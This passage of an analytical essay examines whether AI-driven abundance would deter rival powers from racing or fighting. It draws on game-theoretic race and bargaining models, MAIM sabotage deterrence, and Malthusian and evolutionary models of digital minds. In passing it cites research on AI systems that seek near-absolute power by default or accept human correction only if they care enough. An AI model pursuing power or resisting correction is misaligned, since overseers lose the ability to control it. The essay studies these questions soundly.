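Many particular wants have limits. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. By their figures, the same income would take less than 0.4% of output after thousandfold growth. They argue that in such a world it matters most that rich powers give something, since even 0.1% of an enormous economy could transform everyone else's life. Some goods, such as information, which Drexler mentions, don't need to be divided. For example, B can use the design of a new medicine without taking it from A.

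But even if a small share of resources would satisfy a rival, that doesn't give anyone a reason to provide it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this point about people and a far more capable AI, and adds that if AI remains a tool, the same problem arises with the people who control it. In his model, if resources become a thousand times more productive in the weaker side's hands, it needs only a thousandth of them to live as well as before. A stronger side that doesn't care about, need or fear the weaker one still loses something by leaving it that thousandth. Bostrom and colleagues' argument requires the powerful to have at least a little goodwill.

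### What growth cannot multiply

Status is the clearest limit. Only one country can be the richest, and a party that cares only about its share of the total gains nothing when the total grows. Most parties presumably care about both their standing and their living standards. Suppose a party measures its standing by the logarithm of the ratio between its own resources and its rival's. If standing makes up more than about 71% of the weight in its utility, it would rather have half of today's total than a tenth of a total a thousand times larger. If it cares only about standing, and the loser keeps 10%, it would gamble only if its chance of winning were above 50%, however much the total grew.

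Drexler describes a future in which everyone is rich and today's billionaires are still the richest. That might satisfy a power that wants to keep its rank, but a rising power wants a higher one. If two powers each insist on being first, no amount of wealth can satisfy both.

Territory is similar when people value a place for more than what it produces. In the talk, Drexler suggests that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd in a future of great abundance. This is reasonable for fish and gas, which AI-driven industry could replace, but less convincing for sovereignty over the islands, because growth does not produce more of them. Buying out a claim would not become easier either. Under logarithmic utility, a state that would give up half its wealth to keep a province today would still give up half after becoming a thousand times richer, so its price would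 rise along with its rival's ability to pay.

Drexler concedes that power over others is a problem. Bostrom and colleagues think typical people get diminishing returns from it, and would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. But the people who reach the top of a government are unlikely to be typical in this respect. Their personal stakes also differ from their country's. Drexler's footnote is about a person's own consumption, but a president does not personally receive half the national gain, and may care more about staying in office than about how much richer the country becomes.

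Dominance may also be worth more than a 90% share of resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome, so no expected-utility maximiser could do better than having it. Near-absolute power would then tempt most such agents, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. Abundance is meant to provide those good prospects, but even a generous share of resources would not give a party control over how everyone lives, if that is what it wants.

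Power matters to the weaker party too. B gains resources when it receives 100 units, but A might use its 900 to control what B can do. In one extension of Mohseni's model, people value being able to correct an AI as well as what they consume, and they end up better off than before only if the AI cares about them enough to accept correction. By the same reasoning, a state could become 200 times richer under a rival's rule and still consider itself worse off. Drexler's turning point at fivefold growth is where B starts to gain resources, but B may value its freedom more than those resources.

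### Goals that stay close to linear

Abundance could make people more willing to gamble by satisfying the wants that made them cautious. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that as people become very rich, they satisfy their ordinary wants and spend more and more on the wants that satiate most slowly. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies or build endless shrines to themselves. Ideological goals can be just as open-ended. Believers might value every additional world that lives by their creed.

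Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a person who spends *x* dollars on basics such as food and shelter and *y* dollars on simulations of themselves, for a utility of √*x* + 0.025*y*. (The full example also includes goods that everyone values slightly but that someone acting alone would not buy.) The person spends the first $400 on basics and every dollar after that on simulations, where each extra dollar always adds the same utility.

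If two such people in Drexler's model have $100 each, the threshold for gambling is 62% when the loser keeps 10% of the total and 67% when the loser falls to a tenth of present holdings. If the total grows a thousandfold, the thresholds drop to 50% and 56%, because both people are far past the point where basics matter and the gamble is almost entirely about simulations. Abundance makes gambling more attractive even in the second case, where a failed gamble forfeits nearly all of it, as Drexler's argument requires.

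The numbers are only illustrative, but the effect requires just one want that never satiates, however weak at today's level of wealth. *Moral public goods are a big deal* also suggests that people with such wants could end up owning most resources, since they would more readily trade secure resources near Earth for larger, riskier claims farther out in space. But nobody knows how common these wants would be, and Drexler could reasonably reply that today's leaders have little interest in acquiring galaxies.

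That reply is another reason to negotiate early. Forethought notes that such people might get most of what they want from goods with quickly diminishing value if they bargained now, but would be much harder to satisfy once they were very rich. An agreement made before the boom would have to bind people whose wants might later change.

Parties with linear goals can still have reasons to compromise. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may do better in expectation by striking a deal than by entering a winner-take-all fight. They save whatever the fight would destroy, and if they want different things, each can give up what it values least. But two parties that both want as many resources as possible have little to trade. If they have an equal chance of winning everything and neither minds risk, a guaranteed half is better than fighting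 only because it saves what the fight would destroy.

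## Game-theoretic models of racing and bargaining between rivals

Drexler's May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* presents the choice facing rival powers as a payoff matrix. Each side can either cooperate by seeking defensive stability or seek dominance. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks dominance | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

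Dominance is worth only 5 points more than cooperation because Drexler assumes that a larger share adds little once everyone is rich. The question marks stand for a race whose outcome nobody can predict. If each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0 on average.

With these numbers the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual cooperation to a race, but each does better by seeking dominance whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking dominance and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks dominance, A gets 0 by doing the same and −100 by cooperating. Even a side with a 1% chance of winning should race against a rival that is racing, since its expected payoff is −98, compared with −100 for certain defeat.

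Drexler thinks that well-informed states would cooperate if each had confidence in the other. In his view, they see the race as the only realistic option because they consider defensive stability technically impossible and no state will accept subordination. This may explain why governments rarely discuss the alternative. But a government that came to believe in defensive stability would still be tempted by the extra 5 points, and would still lose 195 if its rival gave in to the same temptation. Under these payoffs, both sides have reason to want an agreement, but neither can expect the other to keep it.

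### How likely detection has to be

If inspectors or spies catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, and both sides then return to an even race worth 0, the expected value of cheating on a cooperator falls to 100(1 − *q*). This is less than 95 when *q* is above 5%, so even poor detection would remove the temptation to cheat.

A state must also worry that its rival will cheat. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 95*p* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and cheating is worth 100*p*(1 − *q*). Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if

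*p* > (100/95)(1 − *q*).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed that the rival will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 11% |

Good detection removes the temptation to cheat. It also protects a state that has misjudged its rival, so the state needs much less trust to cooperate. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a state that is sure its rival will cheat should cheat too.

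The 5% figure depends on Drexler's assumption that dominance adds little. He admits in a footnote that his numbers may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. If winning were worth 200 instead of 100, an even race would be worth 50, and deterring cheating would require detecting it more than 70% of the time.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development by two countries. Detection deters cheating if its probability, *q*, exceeds (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), where *T* is the payoff from cheating undetected, *C* from cooperation and *R* from a race. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the threshold is 32%. At that level, 68% of attempts to cheat would still go undetected, and at Drexler's 5% threshold, 95% would. A government worried that its rival might miscalculate would want far better detection than the threshold.

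Gan also shows that an agreement can stop being worthwhile even if nobody cheats. Both countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power, so a secret programme could move faster the later it began. In his example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but fewer than six if it started two years later. Inspectors would have to find violations faster, at greater cost, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates come from invented payoffs, but any agreement that freezes AI capabilities and lets computing power grow would face the same general problem.

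### Why states fight when they could share a surplus

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight. War is destructive, so some peaceful division of the disputed prize should leave both sides better off than fighting would. If A would win a war with probability *w*, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a fraction *c* of the prize, any peaceful division that gives A between *w* − *c* and *w* + *c* is better for both. Drexler's abundance makes this range much wider, because both sides could lose it in a war.

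Fearon gave several reasons why states might still fail to agree on a deal within the range, one of which is private information. A government knows its own strength better than its rival does, and it has reason to exaggerate that strength to get a better deal. It may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, a state whose AI has found a way into its rival's missile controls can't prove it has access without prompting the rival to fix the flaw that allows it.

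Rivals may also fight because the prize can't be divided, as with a holy site or first place in a ranking. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself, since states can usually offer something else in return. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell went further and treated indivisibility as a commitment problem too. Two states could hold a lottery for the prize, with the same odds as a war but none of the destruction, but they don't because the loser might refuse to hand it over.

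Both writers thought commitment problems could cause war when power was shifting. A rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but it will have little reason to keep the promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell showed that this happens when the shift is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

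A growing lead in AI could be such a shift. Suppose that A and B each hold half a unit and expect the world's resources to grow from 1 unit to 1,000. A fight would leave the winner with 800 units and the loser with 0.05, a tenth of what it has now. If B has an even chance of winning and logarithmic utility, it would value a fight the same as a guaranteed 6.3 units. A could promise B 10 units and keep the other 99% of the total, which would leave both much better off than a fight would.

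But suppose that A's lead will soon cut B's chance of winning to 10%. A fight will then be worth only 0.13 units to B, so A will be able to offer B barely more than that. If B expects such a small offer, it should fight now. The thousandfold gain will be large enough to share, but A can't use it to compensate B in advance, and everything in the world today adds up to only one unit. Trust could still prevent the war, since B should wait if it thinks there is at least a 58% chance that A will leave it a tenth of the total.

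A lead also makes cheating more attractive in Drexler's matrix. If A's chance of winning an open race is *w*, detection deters A only if *q* is above 0.025/(1 − *w*). The threshold is 5% in an even race, 25% if A has a 90% chance of winning and 50% if it has a 95% chance. If *w* is above 97.5%, even certain detection does not deter A, because A would rather race openly than cooperate.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, likewise assesses an agreement by how much breaking it first would improve a side's chance of winning. Inspection alone may reveal a violation without stopping the violator from racing ahead.

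*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country whose AI could easily overpower other countries might reassure them. It could write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow and let outsiders check that the systems comply. But current training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and checking compliance raises unsolved technical problems. Several countries may be able to make stronger commitments together than one could alone, which is a reason to negotiate before one of them is far ahead.

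### What models of AI races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first well-known model of an AI race. Each team has a skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

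If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. With *µ* = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the chance for two teams to zero. This supports Drexler's view that rivals will take fewer risks if they have less to fear from each other's success. But the model also counts against a distributed outcome, since in most versions of it additional competitors make a disaster more likely.

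Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' skills can raise the risk of disaster. When *µ* is 2, two teams at maximum enmity run no risk if neither knows any team's skill. The chance of disaster rises to 33% if each knows its own skill, and to 42% if each knows both. Teams that know they are close cut corners to get ahead. In the model, though, teams choose their safety levels only once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do.

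Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

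In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In some cases, a long enough delay makes a safe pace impossible to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model learn about one another's ability but can't react to one another's conduct. Together, the models suggest that inspectors should reveal whether a state is keeping to the agreed pace, but as little as possible about how fast it could go. This fits Drexler's idea of structured transparency, although a test that measures progress may also reveal ability.

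### How shared danger changes the game

Drexler's matrix leaves out the chance that a race ends in disaster for everyone. Suppose that whoever wins by seeking dominance has a probability *d* of losing control of its AI, and that this would be as bad for both sides as defeat. Seeking dominance against a cooperator is then worth 100 − 200*d*. This is less than the 95 from cooperating if *d* is above 2.5%, so neither side would want to cheat on a cooperator even if cheating were impossible to detect.

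The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes this argument with a different baseline, in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%.

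Cooperation in a stag hunt still requires a lot of trust. In Drexler's matrix, with a 10% chance of disaster and no detection, each side should cooperate only if it is at least 86% sure that the other will. The danger of a race can also weaken the threat to resume racing, which keeps an agreement together. In Gan's scenario where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader preferred to let a cheater get ahead rather than start racing again. No amount of monitoring could deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly.

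Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the stag hunt to argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust its payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race because of catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They raise the value of mutual restraint because they think cooperation and deterrence would make it safer. The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, and each adjustment is a judgement that a supporter of racing could reject. Racing is also still the best response to a rival that races in their final matrix. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think no state is certain to, and that racing could provoke a rival to race.

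The case for racing depends on a breakout being fast. The forum post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who points out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence may amount to using it. The victim would discover the cheating too late to respond, so *q* in the detection model is close to zero, however good the inspectors are.

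*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from the assumption that states care about relative capability. A state's security is its own capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that slows down to improve safety therefore loses security if its rival keeps going. If *ψ* is 1, equal gains in capability leave neither state more secure, as with rivalry over status.

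### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without an agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that suspects a rival of seeking dominance would disable the rival's AI project, starting with covert tampering and escalating to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. In Drexler's matrix, this threat reduces the 100 points that a state expects from seeking dominance alone, and a reduction of just over 5 would be enough to deter it.

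*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let states make dangerous progress without huge data centres. If better security ruled out covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a false report about a data centre could start a nuclear war.

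MAIM also conflicts with Drexler's aim of defensive stability. It works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states reach an understanding not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Drexler wants every major power to become very hard to attack. Under MAIM, a state that began building the defences he proposes could look as if it were preparing to race without fear of attack.

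### Whether uncertainty favours cooperation

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler defends his premise that dominance is a gamble. New algorithms may make an advantage in chips worthless, and weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. Governments also don't know what their rivals have stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that spent years inside critical American infrastructure before anyone discovered it.

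Doubt about who would win does favour agreement. In Drexler's matrix, a state prefers a race to a reliable agreement only if its chance of winning is above 97.5%, and two rivals could hardly both believe that. This threshold is again sensitive to the value of victory. If winning is worth 200, a 65% chance is enough, and two optimistic governments could easily both think their odds are that good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more situations. In its model, racing is hardest to avoid when the rivals are close and neither fears disaster enough.

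Doubt about what a rival is doing has the opposite effect, because it makes cheating harder to detect. Volt Typhoon also suggests that a state that can miss hackers in its own infrastructure for years may miss a secret AI programme abroad.

Uncertainty can also lead to an attack. Suppose a state that strikes its rival's data centres ends up with −50 points. If it sees no prospect of an agreement, it should strike when it thinks its chance of winning the race is below 25%, even if it is mistaken. Drexler accepts that a state that believes it is losing might take extreme measures, including high-altitude nuclear explosions to destroy electronics. He therefore considers it dangerous for either side to become confident of victory. He hopes uncertainty will restrain both sides, but this assumes that they remain roughly equally unsure, which his argument does not guarantee.

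*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about whether a shorter period of uncertainty would be safer. Kreps argues that states miscalculate because they go for a long period without being able to judge each other's progress, and suggests that fast, fairly open development could reduce the danger. Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to neglect safety, and that speed would make this worse. In the same collection, Fearon argues that even a much stronger state could not safely invade a nuclear power, because it could never be sure of destroying every weapon. If he is right, the payoffs of 100 and −100 exaggerate what an AI lead can achieve. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could be enough to provoke an attack.

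### Pressing a rival to cooperate

When a rival won't cooperate, Drexler proposes "coercive cooperation", which means pressuring it towards an arrangement that benefits both sides. Suppose country A has concluded that defensive stability is possible, while country B's generals still plan for victory. A could publish detailed technical studies of the defences, apply ordinary diplomatic pressure, and point out that an unlimited race might destroy both countries. Drexler expects some officials in B to agree and to make the same case within their own government.

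Drexler borrows a distinction between threats and warnings from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe if the punishment would also hurt the state that carries it out. A warning describes what will happen anyway. Drexler prefers warnings because the dangers of a race are real whether or not a state mentions them, and because warnings are less provocative.

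Warnings can help if B has underestimated those dangers or never considered an agreement. They help less if B already understands both and expects A to cheat. Drexler also suggests that if B refuses an agreement despite knowing that defensive stability is feasible, A may see this as a sign of hostility and step up its military preparations. But he writes in the same essay that deterrence becomes indistinguishable from seeking offensive superiority when the effects of AI are this uncertain. B could reasonably see A's preparations as a bid for dominance unless it could check what A was building.

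## Population and evolution models of how abundance could be used up

Drexler's model divides a thousandfold gain between two parties but leaves out how many people each party has to support. If that number grows too, each person's share shrinks, and rivals could lose the motive for restraint that abundance gives them. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism in 1798. When people earn more than they need to survive, more of their children live and the population grows. The same land then has to feed more people, so income per head falls until the population stops growing. Better farming tools therefore eventually lead to a larger population that is no richer than before.

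If output grows at rate *g* and the number of claimants grows at rate *n*, income per head grows at *g* − *n*. Claimants are all those who live on a share of that output, and they could one day include digital minds.

### Evidence from before the Industrial Revolution

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the theory on the years from 1 to 1500. Comparing technology with population directly would prove little, because large populations may also invent more. Ashraf and Galor therefore compared countries by how productive their land was and how early farming began there, since population growth in the period could not have caused either difference. An early start in farming gave a society a long lead in technology.

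Countries with better land and technology had significantly denser populations, but their living standards were not significantly higher. Malthus's theory predicts this, although income estimates for the period are rough, so a small effect could have been missed.

Since the Industrial Revolution, output has grown faster than population, and people in rich countries have had fewer children. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this can last. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, he calculates that if income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Settling other galaxies would not help enough, because even if settlers travelled at nearly the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only eightfold each time the travel time doubled, and exponential growth would eventually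 overtake that.

### How long a thousandfold gain lasts

Ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024, enough to absorb a thousandfold gain in output if output then stops growing. The table shows how long it would take for each party's income per head to fall back to today's level.

| Growth in claimants | 90% share (1,800 times present holdings) | 50% share (1,000 times) | 10% share (200 times) |
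|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 753 years | 694 years | 532 years |
| Doubling every year | 10.8 years | 10 years | 7.6 years |
| Doubling every month | 10.8 months | 10 months | 7.6 months |

The first row uses a rate slightly above the world's present population growth. If only humans draw on the gain, it could last for centuries. The other rows apply to minds that run on computers. Their owners could copy these minds as fast as they could obtain hardware. A shortage of hardware would probably slow monthly doubling long before the tenth month, but the hardware supply could also grow quickly if factories built more factories.

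The table seems to support Drexler in one respect, since taking 90% instead of 10% adds only about three doublings. But a party that wants as many citizens, soldiers or believers as possible would value resources linearly, because once everyone lives at subsistence, nine times the resources support nine times as many people. For such a party, a 56% chance of winning would justify a gamble that requires 94% under logarithmic utility.

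### How a fast-growing minority takes over

Most people may choose to have few children and stay rich, but a minority that doesn't can come to outnumber them. Drexler himself raised this problem in a 1991 book he co-wrote on nanotechnology. One of its chapters, Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, describes a scenario in which 99% of people respond to wealth by having fewer children while the other 1% grows by 5% a year and becomes the majority in 95 years. As a real example, the chapter cites the Hutterites, a fairly wealthy religious group in North America that averaged ten children per woman.

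Biologists and game theorists describe this process with the replicator equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)

Here *x*ᵢ is a type's share of the total, *f*ᵢ is its growth rate and *F* is the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares. A type gains share whenever it grows faster than the average. With two types, the ratio between their shares changes exponentially. If one has a 10% yearly advantage, its share rises from 1% to 50% in 46 years and to 99% in 92 years.

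The equation assumes that descendants keep the traits that made their ancestors multiply, but human children often don't. If a group had a 5% growth advantage but 3% of its members left each year to join the majority, its share would level off at 40%. This limit might not apply to digital minds, because a copy starts with the same values as the original.

Drexler's case for sharing assumes that people value extra wealth less as they grow richer, and selection could also undermine this assumption. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, cites Drexler and accepts that greater wealth makes more bargains acceptable if the assumption holds. But he notes that it is a contingent fact about modern human psychology and may change. Parties that always want more resources would tend to acquire more of them, so their attitudes could become more common.

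### Hanson on copied minds and the space frontier

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers what would happen if people could copy human brains into computers before anyone built human-level AI. Employers could keep adding copies of a good worker until the wage barely covered the cost of running one more. Hanson expects these "uploads" to reproduce quickly and wages to fall. Evolution would favour uploads that valued life even when it was hard or short.

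Because total wealth would still rise, Hanson thinks everyone could gain by accepting uploads, or at worst by taxing them. People who lived on wages would do badly without a share of that tax, but owners of computers or land could become very rich. Everyone alive today could therefore gain a lot even as income per head fell, as long as they owned something and could keep it.

In the later *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson agrees that nanotechnology could vastly increase production, but expects the gain in income per person to last only "until population levels could catch up". He also accuses Drexler of wishful thinking for supposing that people would feel they had enough.

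Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies selection to space. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever arrives first owns the star, because nobody enforces claims to unoccupied ones. Each colony's expected number of surviving seeds is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources available for seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed and *A* is the number of seeds needed for one to survive the journey.

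At the leading edge, *G* falls to 1. If colonies there produced more than one surviving seed each, some could launch earlier or fly farther and pull ahead, so competition pushes colonies to use any surplus to spread faster. Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks.

This result depends on the lack of enforceable property rights and on enough generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a study from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which allows many generations. In the study's own model, colonists travel so far that there are only a few generations. With the same 10% advantage per generation, two generations would raise a fast type's share from 1% to only about 1.2%.

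### Rivals who want the race

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two dangers. In one, all the parties waste resources on a race and would prefer to slow down together. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they can avoid this danger because they have something to negotiate about.

The other danger comes from what he calls "locust-like" values, which favour growth and consumption for their own sake. He considers Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", that agents with good values can use whatever strategies their competitors use. Under this assumption, someone who wants a galaxy full of happy people can compete as ruthlessly as someone who wants it full of paperclips, and the two differ only in how they finally use it. But suppose that burning a galaxy would get a colonist to the next one 1% faster. Neither of these two would burn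 it, because both want to use it, but a locust would. No treaty could persuade the locust to stop, because it values the race itself.

Carlsmith admits that this example is "a little cheat-sy", since he chose the competitor's values to defeat the assumption. Nobody has shown that such agents would arise. But selection can favor them even if nobody designs them, since agents that come to value growth for itself may outcompete those that treat it as a means. Drexler's two-party model does not include such a rival, which would use any share it was offered to acquire the rest.

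### How bad the result would be

Writers who expect competition to shape the future disagree about whether to fear it. *Iterate the Game* argues that subsistence need not involve suffering. If efficient computation doesn't require conscious minds, nobody will suffer, and if it does, miserable minds will have no advantage over happy ones. Assadi's account makes this last claim less reassuring, because he thinks competition might give digital workers more fear of performing badly as well as more joy in their work.

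Bostrom is more pessimistic. According to a footnote in *Iterate the Game*, his essay *The Future of Human Evolution* imagines uploads that hand over one task after another to specialised services, including decisions about their own lives. Uploads that keep doing things for themselves are like people who grow vegetables as a hobby, and more efficient competitors may eventually displace them. In a more extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom's later work, digital minds stop having experiences because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

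An economy without consciousness would have no suffering, as the Foresight authors point out, but it would also have nothing that makes life worth living. Carlsmith thinks competition might not lead there, because any mind intelligent enough to build spaceships and understand itself might be conscious. He suggests that a locust world could resemble nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He still considers a very bad result plausible enough to justify constraining competition. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) makes the more hopeful argument that evolution can favour cooperation and fairness when extra resources bring diminishing returns. This may not hold if agents can turn every extra resource into another copy of themselves.

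Assadi leaves the question open. He defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not that direction is good. His main example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory.

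### Limits on copying and secure property

*Limits and Downsides* shows that if a government keeps redistributing resources equally and lets people reproduce without limit, each person's share shrinks until it can't sustain life. The chapter concludes that whoever creates a new being must provide for it, whether it is a child, a pet or an AI.

Under this rule, a group that grows must support its new members from its own share. In Drexler's two-party example, if A copied its citizens until they were poor, B would still have 100 units for its original population. *Iterate the Game* similarly predicts that "pockets" of surplus will survive among much larger populations living at subsistence, and suggests these pockets could be far bigger than our entire world.

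A limit on copying would go further and prevent the crowded populations from arising. But copying a program is easy to hide, and a single illegal copy that doubled every month would become a billion in 30 months. Inspectors would probably do better to monitor the computers and power stations that such a population needs.

*Splitting the Sun Equally* sketches a system of secure property in which each of nine billion people owns an equal share of the Sun's output. Anyone who collects more than their share has to rent the extra from other owners. Each share would be worth about 2,000 times the energy all of humanity uses now. If one owner's descendants doubled in number every year and lived only on that share, their energy per head would fall to today's level in about 44 years. The other owners would be unaffected as long as the law was enforced, which the sketch assumes.

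Fixing shares permanently also makes inequality permanent. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that people with permanently small shares would still suffer and die from causes that more resources could have prevented. This gives them a reason to resist the settlement later, even if it made them richer at first.

### Strong local defence

Property could survive without a world court if every owner could defend their own. Assadi gives the historical example of the Andaman Islands, where people could keep hunting and gathering, however many farmers lived elsewhere, until ships could reach them. If defence were similarly strong in space, peoples could ignore their faster-growing neighbours.

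It is uncertain whether defence would have the advantage in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance at about 80%, but Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so confident. Assadi adds that slower groups might have to compete hard first and pursue their own values only once they were safe. They would have to give up consumption for a distant reward, and might lose interest in that reward along the way.

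Unequal growth can also overcome a defender's advantage. If a country could hold off an attacker with up to a thousand times its resources, an equally rich neighbour that grew 10% a year faster would pass that limit in 69 years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a much more sudden shift, in which resources in space might give one power a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. That power could then dominate the others without fighting them. Defensive stability among rivals on Earth would therefore not be enough if one of them could expand freely into space.

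### Agreements before expansion

Rivals could instead divide the resources of space before anyone takes them. Foresight Institute's seminar notes, *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations*, discuss paying everyone an income from shared natural resources, as Alaska does. Each person would then have a stake in the expansion without going to space.

The first difficulty is deciding who gets a share. The seminar notes criticise the international division of radio frequencies for giving every nation a slot regardless of size, which left small nations with large amounts of bandwidth to sell. Dividing by headcount instead would reward groups that increased their numbers before the count, and digital minds could do that overnight. The notes therefore suggest counting everyone at once. Anyone born or created later would have to live on what their parents or makers gave them, which fits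 the rule in *Limits and Downsides*.

Past agreements offer limited encouragement. The Antarctic Treaty kept rival states from establishing sovereignty over a continent, but as The New Atlantis notes, it gave nobody property rights, and Antarctica's resources remain undeveloped. The treaty shows that rivals can agree not to take something, which is easier than agreeing how to divide it. The International Seabed Authority was meant to share the profits of deep-sea mining fairly. According to the Prindle Institute (2024), the United States refused to ratify the treaty that created the authority, which had not yet authorised any commercial mining.

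Uncertainty about the value of resources could make people more willing to share them, since nobody knows which claims will matter. *Space Resources, Common Property, and the Collective Action Problem* expects this uncertainty to make agreement harder, because states struggle to settle on basic principles and each tries to shape the new organisation in its favour. A temporary rule might be easier to accept. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests norms that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

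Timing matters because a fast-growing group is easiest to restrain while it is small. With a 10% growth advantage, a group that starts at 1% of the total takes 46 years to reach half. If it doubles every year while the others don't grow, it takes less than seven years.

### Whether enforcement needs a single controller

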